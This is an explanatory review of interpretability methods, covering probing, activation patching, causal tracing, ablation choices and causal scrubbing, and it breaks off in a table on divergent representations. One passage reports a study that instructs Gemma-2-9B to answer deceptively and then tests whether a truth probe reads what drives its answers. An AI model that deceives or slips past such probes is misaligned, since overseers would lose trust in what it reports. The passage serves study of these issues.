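# Describing How a Neural Network Normally Computes Versus Controlling It Through Interventions

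## Two aims: describing a model and controlling it

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what those quantities do. Researchers want to describe how a network arrives at its ordinary outputs and to change what it does, for instance to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. The same tools serve both aims, and researchers who succeed at one often present the result as evidence of the other. Sometimes it is good evidence, but judging when requires a rough picture of the networks and a stricter definition of each aim.

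### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns language models with the transformer design, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard account. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand, and then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a token's position; it adds to it. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, and layer $\ell$ updates it in two steps:

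$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term carries information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works at each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP's neurons are the individual numbers that $\sigma$ outputs.

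After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", because this single number shows which answer the model scores higher and by how much.

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation. An experimenter can subtract one of these contributions, or swap it for another, and then run the later layers on the result.

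The weights of a network, such as $W_1$ and $W_2$, come from training and stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and token position, so it changes with the input. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights rather than to the input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating the network as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. The simplest kind of intervention, usually written $do(h := \tilde h)$, replaces the function for a variable $h$ with a constant $\tilde h$ and recomputes everything downstream.

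Ordinary inputs produce only a small fraction of the values an activation vector could take. The values they produce without any intervention make up the model's natural distribution. An intervention can set the activation to any vector, inside that distribution or far outside it, and this causes much of the conflict between describing a model and controlling it.

### What each aim asks for

A description is a claim about which internal steps produce a model's behaviour on a stated set of ordinary inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define success for such a claim. Suppose an explanation $E$ of a model $M$ predicts an intermediate state $s_i$ for each layer $i$. Then $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ over a set of data $D$ to the extent that each $s_i$ closely matches $M$'s actual activation $x_i$ at that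 layer, for inputs in $D$. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. For example, a calculator and a child who has memorised the times tables both answer 56 to 7 × 8, so an account of how the calculator works is behaviourally faithful to the child but wrong about how the child gets the answer.

The definition does not specify a measure for "closely" or for the translation between the terms of the explanation and the numbers in the network. Geiger and colleagues build these choices into a graded notion of faithfulness, which requires a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic that summarizes the scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on what someone wants the explanation for. Under any choice of measure, faithfulness is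 still relative to $D$, so a faithful account of how a model adds two-digit numbers need not describe how it adds ten-digit ones.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to bring about reliable, targeted changes in behaviour from outside, without necessarily understanding the underlying computation. For example, training on human ratings changes how a chatbot behaves, although nobody has located the parts responsible. To make a claim of control testable, researchers have to specify the behaviour they are targeting, the contexts in which the change should hold, and the side effects they will accept, but not how the change happens inside the model.

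Control often does rely on some knowledge of the internals, because someone has to choose what to change and by how much. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for internal estimates that guide interventions, works out how much knowledge that takes in a simple case. Suppose the quantity to control is $z(h) = b_T + \beta_T^\top h$, the controller's estimate of it is $\hat z(h) = b_E + \beta_E^\top h$, and the allowed edits can move the activation from its starting point $h_0$ only along directions in some subspace $U$. The estimate is then right on every state the controller can reach if and only if

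$$z(h_0) = \hat z(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad P_U(\beta_T - \beta_E) = 0,$$

where $P_U$ projects onto $U$. In words: it must be right at the start and right about the directions in which the edits push. If an activation has three coordinates and the controller can move only two of them, a wrong coefficient on the third does no harm, provided the estimate is right at the start. A description has to be right about the states that ordinary inputs produce, whereas an estimate for control has to be right about the states that the edits produce. These may be quite different sets.

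Accuracy may not even be enough for good control. In one of Erramilli's tasks, a monitor perfectly separated policy violations from harmless requests but still allocated a limited number of interventions poorly, because it did not account for how much worse some violations were than others.

### A network small enough to check

An invented example shows how far apart the two aims can lie. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

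$$s = \max(0, x), \quad d = \max(0, -x), \quad y = s + d, \quad z = s$$

Suppose the ordinary inputs are 1, 2 and 3. On these inputs, the network copies $x$ into $s$, and both outputs copy $s$. This description is correct at every step, and it can omit the neuron $d$ because $d$ is zero on all three inputs.

Now suppose someone wants to raise $y$ by 5 and leave $z$ alone, and may change only the hidden neurons. The description points to $s$, and $s$ is no use, since whatever one does to it shows up in both outputs. Someone who knows nothing about the network and tries neurons at random will soon find that setting $d$ to 5 does the job. For $x = 2$:

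| | $s$ | $d$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 5 to $s$ | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Set $d$ to 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The describer therefore has a true account but no good place to intervene. The tinkerer has an intervention that works on every ordinary input, but would be wrong to conclude that $y$ normally gets its value from $d$. Later sections call a neuron like $d$ a hidden pathway, meaning that it is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under the intervention.

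The description and the intervention both work only for the stated inputs. At $x = -2$ the network has $s = 0$ and $d = 2$, which gives $y = 2$ and $z = 0$. The description fails here because $y$ does come from $d$. The intervention also fails. It should raise $y$ from 2 to 7, but setting $d$ to 5 raises it only to 5.

### Why watching the network is not enough

Describing a model also requires interventions, because observation alone can show what information the model's activations contain but not whether the model uses it. The standard tool for observation is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations without changing them. If we add a third neuron to the little network that copies $x$ and has no outgoing connections, a probe on that neuron will read the input perfectly, even though the neuron has no effect on the rest of the network.

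The same mistake is possible with real models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between information being available in a representation and that information being used causally. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a probe may not be detecting the property it was meant to detect. A probe for grammatical category can detect which word is present and predict the category from that, because particular words tend to belong to particular categories.

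*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate as its answer. The experimenters trained a linear probe on the final layer in these trials to predict the right candidate. In one condition, the probe reached 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate. The final layer therefore contained information about the right answer, but that information did not determine the output. A later step may still have used it but given more weight to something else.

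To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, one has to take the information away and see what happens. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall the best-known result of this kind. Probes read parts of speech from the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information those probes relied on, BERT's language modelling barely suffered. According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, doubts about unverified probing results probably helped to push the field towards interventions, which became popular around 2020. The basic measurement since then has been the indirect effect. For an output measure $m$, an input $x$ and an internal component $z$ with natural value $z_1$, it is

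$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

the difference between an untouched run and one in which the experimenter has set $z$ to some other value. Activation patching, the subject of the next section, is a family of ways to choose $z_2$.

Saying that a model represents a property now partly means saying how it would respond to interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for representation, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching in activations from an input that has the property. Observation alone can test only the first condition.

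The two aims can also look alike because one experiment can both test a description and attempt control. For example, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. They then broke a truth probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. Some features, the shared ones, ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the model's answer, while others ranked high only for the probe. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

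The 27% figure makes the gap look larger than it is. Over five repetitions, the figures were 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only features, and some gap was expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did, while changing the answers less. This is good evidence that the probe reads something different from what the model uses.

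On a set of 800 statements, the same ablation changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and it did not make the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues say that it controls the output but does not restore honesty. It also explains little about how the model arrives at its answers. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablations in general can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

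### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues classify these questions using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl distinguished three kinds of causal question and showed that evidence that answers an easier kind is not enough by itself to answer a harder one. Their running example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | Question about refusal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
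|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do activations at this layer differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model computes or uses refusal there |
| Effect of an intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | This change alters refusal on the tested prompts | Whether the model ordinarily refuses in this way; whether the effect survives new prompts |
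| Counterfactual for one run | On this prompt, where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse? | A claim about this run | Other prompts, and the mechanism in general |

A claim about the natural mechanism needs more evidence than any one row provides. If changing a set of components changes the output, that change is sufficient to shift the behaviour. Calling the set "the mechanism" also implies that the model needs those components and that no other route produces the same behaviour. Similarly, if adding a direction to a model's activations (a steering vector) reliably makes the model more polite, that direction can be used to control politeness. Before saying that the model represents politeness along that direction, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of text, that it is specific to politeness, and ideally that it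 fits together with the rest of the computation as a variable in an algorithm should. Even then, the evidence may fit several explanations that nobody has yet managed to tell apart.

The counterfactuals in the third row seem easy to observe in a network when the change is to particular numbers. A patient cannot take the drug and also not take it, but a network can process the same prompt twice, once with the change and once without. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to observe. To find out whether the model would have refused "had it recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must decide which of its numbers make up that recognition and which to hold fixed, and rerunning the prompt does not settle that choice.

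Writers can easily blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their methods support. The count depends on verbs like "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so it measures ambiguity at least as much as error.

Geiger and colleagues argue that describing how a model computes gives some control over it, but that controlling it does not show how it reasons. If swapping a component's value between two ordinary runs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts, the experimenter has found a way to control the model. But steering can also change a part of the network that has the same value for every possible input, and swapping values between runs would never reveal that part. In the little network, for example, swapping $d$ between runs only replaces zero with zero. Barez and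 colleagues are more doubtful that a description gives control. They argue that a mechanism that has passed causal tests may still not give reliable control, for instance because other components compensate when one is changed. The two positions are compatible if Geiger and colleagues mean less by "control" than Barez and colleagues do. For example, swapping $s$ changes $y$ exactly as the description predicts, but it also changes $z$.

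These disagreements come from two opposed starting points. The first is that control is the real test of understanding, because explaining something partly means making it possible to manipulate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes this idea of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward, and some researchers also argue that interpretability should be judged by whether its interventions work. The second is that control is a separate question from understanding. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) therefore calls for an independent check on any claim about mechanism, such as a task whose correct internal state can be calculated exactly, or a network compiled from a known program.

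## Activation patching: what replacing an activation measures

The indirect effect is the difference in output between an untouched run and a run in which the experimenter has set one component to another value. In activation patching, that value usually comes from running the same model on a different prompt. The result depends on which prompt supplies the value, which run receives it and how the experimenter scores the output.

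### One experiment, step by step

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, uses a typical pair of prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which activations carry the difference, the experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the experimenter saves its activations.
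2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the experimenter records the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". ("Corrupted" here just means that the prompt leads to a different answer.)
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at one layer and token position, with the saved one. The later layers then compute on the result.

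Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run (invented numbers). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale, where LD is the logit difference:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} \approx 0.57$$

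A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where patching affects the result.

Activation patching shows only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that "The Colosseum is in" is an English sentence, a statement about a location and a mention of one landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian translation finds where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. Neither will reveal a component that works the same way on both prompts in the pair, such as one that makes the model answer with a place name, even if the answer depends on it.

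The measured effect of a patch also depends on the score used. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on a much-studied task in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In their corrupted runs the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, they missed a head known to push the model towards the wrong name when they used probability, but found it when they used the logit difference. Logit differences can mislead as well, because a patch that just damages the model also lowers the logit of the wrong answer,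 which can look like a partial recovery.

### Restoring an activation and removing it

The experiment above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that the two tests can give opposite results. In both circuits, components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output, and A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

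| Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with clean A | Clean run with corrupted A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, restoring A does nothing because B is still corrupted, while removing A breaks the behaviour. In the OR circuit, restoring A is enough, while removing it does nothing because B is still there. An experimenter who only denoises will therefore miss both inputs of the AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss both inputs of the OR circuit. Since A carries half of what the AND circuit needs and restoring it still changes nothing, the claim in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output after denoising means the relevant information was somewhere else is too strong.

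A successful restoration can also fail to reveal earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then uses the combination to raise the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, since its clean value already reflects what the head did in the clean run, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the needed information passes, and may leave out everything before it.

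### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of denoising that needs only one prompt, and called it causal tracing. They corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that name its subject. They then restore clean activations one place at a time and watch the probability of the right answer. For a prompt with subject $s$, relation $r$ and correct answer $o$, the effect of restoring the activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

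$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide this by the probability that the noise took away:

$$\frac{p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}$$

In one of their examples, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 after noise. If restoring some activation brought it back to 0.50 (an invented value), the raw effect would be 0.499 and the normalised effect

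$$\frac{0.50 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.54.$$

The raw and normalised effects are close only because the model was nearly certain in the clean run. If the clean probability had been 0.10 and the restored probability 0.05, the raw effect would have been 0.049 and the normalised effect about 0.5.

Meng and colleagues averaged the raw effect over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. Noise cost the right answer 18.6 percentage points of probability on average, and restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, won back 8.7 of them. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. (Whether this tells anyone where to edit a fact is a separate question, which the section on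 weight editing takes up.)

Maps of this kind are less precise than they look. Restoring a single MLP layer often has little effect, so experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, the peaks from joint restoration were 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. A peak at layer 15 therefore reflects the joint effect of a group of layers around 15. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method, with the same kind of noise, window and normalisation, to models that fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right.

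### What to put in place of an activation

The replacement value can come from several sources, including a matched prompt and a noised prompt. These sources differ in how far they move the model from states it reaches on its own.

| Method | What the experimenter uses | Distance from the natural distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero in every coordinate | Often large, since the component may never output zero |
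| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | Usually moderate, though no input need produce the average |
| Gaussian noise | A corrupted run whose starting vectors contain noise | Large if the noise is strong, since training contained no such inputs |
| Matched prompt | The component's value on a similar prompt | None for the vector itself, but its combination with the rest of the run may be new |
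| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms performance least | Unconstrained |

Mean ablation seems safer than it is. If a component outputs either 1 or −1, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. Optimal ablation searches for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x \mid do(z = a))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it does the task. Because $a^*$ is the same for every input, it removes whatever the component encoded about the particular input, and because it is the least harmful constant, it limits the damage that comes merely from inserting a strange value. But nothing in the formula keeps $a^*$ near the natural distribution, and an optimiser may find a constant that helps the model by an unusual route.

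Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* contains the best argument for taking values from other prompts. When researchers call a component unimportant for a task, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work just as well without it. Inserting the component's value from a random other input tests that claim, because the value keeps every usual property of the component's output except its connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation instead test a slightly different model. Newer tools have not eliminated this problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a warning that patching can produce activations outside the usual distribution, especially with zero ablation.

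Zhang and Nanda repeated earlier noise-based experiments with matched prompts to measure how much the choice between the two can matter. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of patching MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise. With matched prompts the peak nearly vanished, and it was two to five times lower across the window sizes they tried. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they found different sets of heads with the two methods.

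They suspected that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information. Attention heads called name movers normally copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. On matched prompts, which swap the two names' roles, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a matched prompt (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise.

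This 2023 evidence comes from small models, and Zhang and Nanda called it tentative. They did not conclude that the results with noise were illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper peaks. Still, a peak that appears only with noise seems a poor basis for describing the model's ordinary computation. Matched prompts are the better default, though inserting an activation from one ordinary run into another can still produce a combination that would not normally occur. The next section covers the geometry of such states.

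### Why a patch effect differs from an ordinary contribution

Even with natural values, the effect of a patch need not equal what the component normally contributes. One reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the loss. When researchers disable name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally do little take over part of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" by McGrath and colleagues, in which the compensation was about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that ordinarily adds 1.0 to the logit difference shows a patch effect of only 0.3. This effect shows how well the model does without the head, which is useful for control, but it understates the head's part in the normal computation. A backup head that is inactive until the patch is a hidden pathway, like the neuron $d$ in the little network.

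The other reason is that a component's effect depends on the state of everything else. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive how much. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output score when the model runs on prompt $u$ while one component takes its value from prompt $v$, with cl for clean and co for corrupted. Removing and restoring the component then have the effects

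$$E_{\text{remove}} = Y(\text{cl}, \text{cl}) - Y(\text{cl}, \text{co}), \qquad E_{\text{restore}} = Y(\text{co}, \text{cl}) - Y(\text{co}, \text{co}),$$

and the interaction is $I = E_{\text{remove}} - E_{\text{restore}}$. For component A in the AND circuit, removal has an effect of 1 and restoration 0, so $I = 1$. In the OR circuit it is the other way round and $I = -1$. Real components fall between these cases or beyond them. One name mover in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575 when restored but lowered it by only 0.294 when removed, an interaction of −2.281. The first measurement ranks it as the most important head in the model, the second as the twelfth.

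Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on the interaction:

$$|I| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ measures how sharply the output score curves as a function of the residual stream. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the curvature and the interaction can be nonzero, and the possible size of the interaction grows with the distance between the clean and patched values. The researchers checked this by gradually moving the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

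The similarity of the prompts therefore affects which components seem important. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, removing and restoring ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger GPT-2 models and on the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On the harder tasks, the correlation fell further in larger models, to as little as 0.15 on the name task (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on a year-comparison task (GPT-2 XL).

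Corrupted prompts that are very close to the original can hide relevant heads. Four induction heads help detect the repeated name, but a ranking by removal puts none of them in the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swaps the names, and puts one of them second when it uses unrelated names. Heads that respond to the repetition show up only if the corrupted prompt removes it, which requires a larger change.

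Interaction and self-repair overlap but are not the same. Four of the known backup heads have negative interactions, which suggests they are redundant with the name movers, yet removing the name movers barely changed the effects of three of them. Another backup head interacted little with the rest of the model, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Patching one head at a time could not have revealed this difference between interaction and self-repair.

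The finding also weakens a common check on these methods, which is to test them on transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer is available. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method can pass on these networks without having to handle the interactions that make real models difficult.

### Testing a whole circuit

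Researchers usually go beyond ranking single components and propose a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Interactions between components make this test hard to interpret. The published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed those 26, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they removed all 144, it fell by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone, so without the circuit these heads favour the wrong name.

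Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method tests a hypothesis about what each part of a circuit computes, as well as which parts belong to the circuit. The researcher states the hypothesis, and the test replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so should be harmless. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, node B computes whether the second does, node D computes whether either of them does, and the third number and node C are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making many such random replacements at once. If the network's average performance drops, the hypothesis omits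 or misdescribes something that matters.

A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples from synthetic networks in which the replacements improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. A hypothesis can also pass because it is uninformative. The hypothesis that every part of the network matters in every detail permits almost no replacements, so it is unlikely to fail.

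A deeper problem is that several different circuits may pass the same tests, even with better scoring. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts on tiny networks, shows this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several subcircuits, each missing some of the neurons, give the right answer on all four possible inputs, and they are not just larger and smaller versions of one another.

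Intervening on neurons outside the two leading candidates hardly affected the behaviour when the inserted values stayed within the normal range, but values far outside that range broke both candidates. A proposed circuit may therefore describe the ordinary computation well but poorly predict the effects of a strong intervention.

The series then used clean and corrupted runs to separate the candidates. Restoring and removing the subcircuit itself did not help, because several scored perfectly on both tests. Restoring and removing everything outside it singled out one set of neurons, but the several possible choices of connections between those neurons all scored the same. If tests of this kind cannot identify a single circuit in a network with four hidden neurons, there is little reason to assume that the first good circuit found in a large language model is the only one. Tests that examine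 the weights as well as the activations might distinguish the remaining candidates, and the series proposes to try these next.

### What a patching result licenses

In the Space Needle example, the experiment supports the claim that restoring these activations recovers 54% of the lost probability of "Seattle" on this prompt, with this noise on the subject. This does not show that the model stores the fact there. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching finds where information takes effect while the model runs, but the patched component may only be passing on something that other weights computed. The result also depends on the prompt pairs the experimenter chose, so it cannot be assumed to hold for other prompts.

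To use a patching result to describe how the model normally computes, researchers have to show that the result holds across different corrupted prompts, that the effects of restoring and removing the component both fit the proposed mechanism, and that patching several components together has the effect the mechanism predicts. They should rely mostly on activation values from natural runs, because an effect that appears only with zeros or heavy noise may come from a state the model never enters by itself.

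For control, it does not matter whether a patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" works through the network's normal computation, but the experimenter still has to show that it works on other prompts and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The usual score, the difference between two logits, is poorly suited to checking for side effects because it ignores every other token and stays the same if the patch raises or lowers both logits equally. A measure of change in the whole output distribution, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would reflect these side effects.

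## How interventions push activations outside the natural distribution

A patch between two ordinary runs inserts only values that the model produces by itself, but the patched activation may combine values that never occur together. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this must happen for most shapes of natural distribution, measure it for three common methods, and examine when it is harmful. They call an intervened activation divergent when it lies outside the set of activations that ordinary inputs of the intended class produce. For example, if a patch is meant to make a model treat a Rome prompt as a Paris prompt, the patched activation is divergent unless some ordinary Paris prompt produces it.

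### Why swapping natural values can give an unnatural state

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and its natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. An experimenter takes the first coordinate from a source run and the second from a target run. Choose two states on the edge of the disc:

$$h^{\text{src}} = c + (r, 0), \qquad h^{\text{trg}} = c + (0, r)$$

The patched state is $\hat h = c + (r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

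$$\|\hat h - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

Both runs were natural, but the patched state is 41% further from the centre than any natural state.

This proves only that some pairs of states give a divergent patch. If the states fill the disc evenly, a patch between two random states lands outside it about 9.5% of the time. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, swapping half the coordinates puts the patched state outside the ball for nearly half of random pairs, though usually by no more than about 1% of the radius.

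Grant and colleagues also work out exactly which shapes are safe. Let $I_i$ be the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes in the natural set $\mathcal{M}$. Then no coordinate patch can leave $\mathcal{M}$ if and only if

$$\mathcal{M} = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d,$$

which means that every combination of individually natural values is itself natural. If this holds, patches are clearly safe. To prove the converse, pick any such combination $(t_1, \ldots, t_d)$. Start from a natural state whose first coordinate is $t_1$, patch in $t_2$ from a state that has it, then $t_3$, and so on. If no patch ever leaves the set, the final state must belong to it, and that state is the chosen combination.

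If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the only safe shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues give such boxes as the only exception in their main text, but their theorem also allows some non-convex shapes, such as a rectangular grid of separate points. A square turned by 45 degrees is not safe unless the experimenter turns the axes to match. Safety therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the network.

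Real activations can form shapes very different from a box, such as a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one day's average to another, it cut across the inside of the loop, and the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they followed the loop instead, the outputs stayed much closer to those the model gives without intervention (a cumulative distance of 0.34, against 0.93 for the straight line). They had fitted the loop as a smooth curve through the seven averages, so the points between days are estimates of natural activations.

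The theorem also covers ordinary activation patching if we treat the activations at all token positions in a layer as a single long vector. Overwriting the landmark's activation in the Colosseum prompt with one from the Eiffel Tower prompt is then a coordinate patch. By a middle layer, attention has already moved information from "Colosseum" to later positions, so the patched run combines an Eiffel Tower activation with activations at those positions that carry information about Rome. Possibly no prompt produces this combination, even though each activation in it is natural.

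### Divergence in language models

Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise disrupts attention patterns was early, indirect evidence of divergence from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues measured this divergence directly for three methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space and swaps only the part of an activation that lies along them.

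| Method | How it changes the activation | Natural activations for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions | Activations from prompts that are naturally in the intended condition |
| SAE reconstruction | Replaces the activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it | The original activations |
| DAS | Swaps the part along the learned directions | Activations from inputs that naturally have the values the swap should create |

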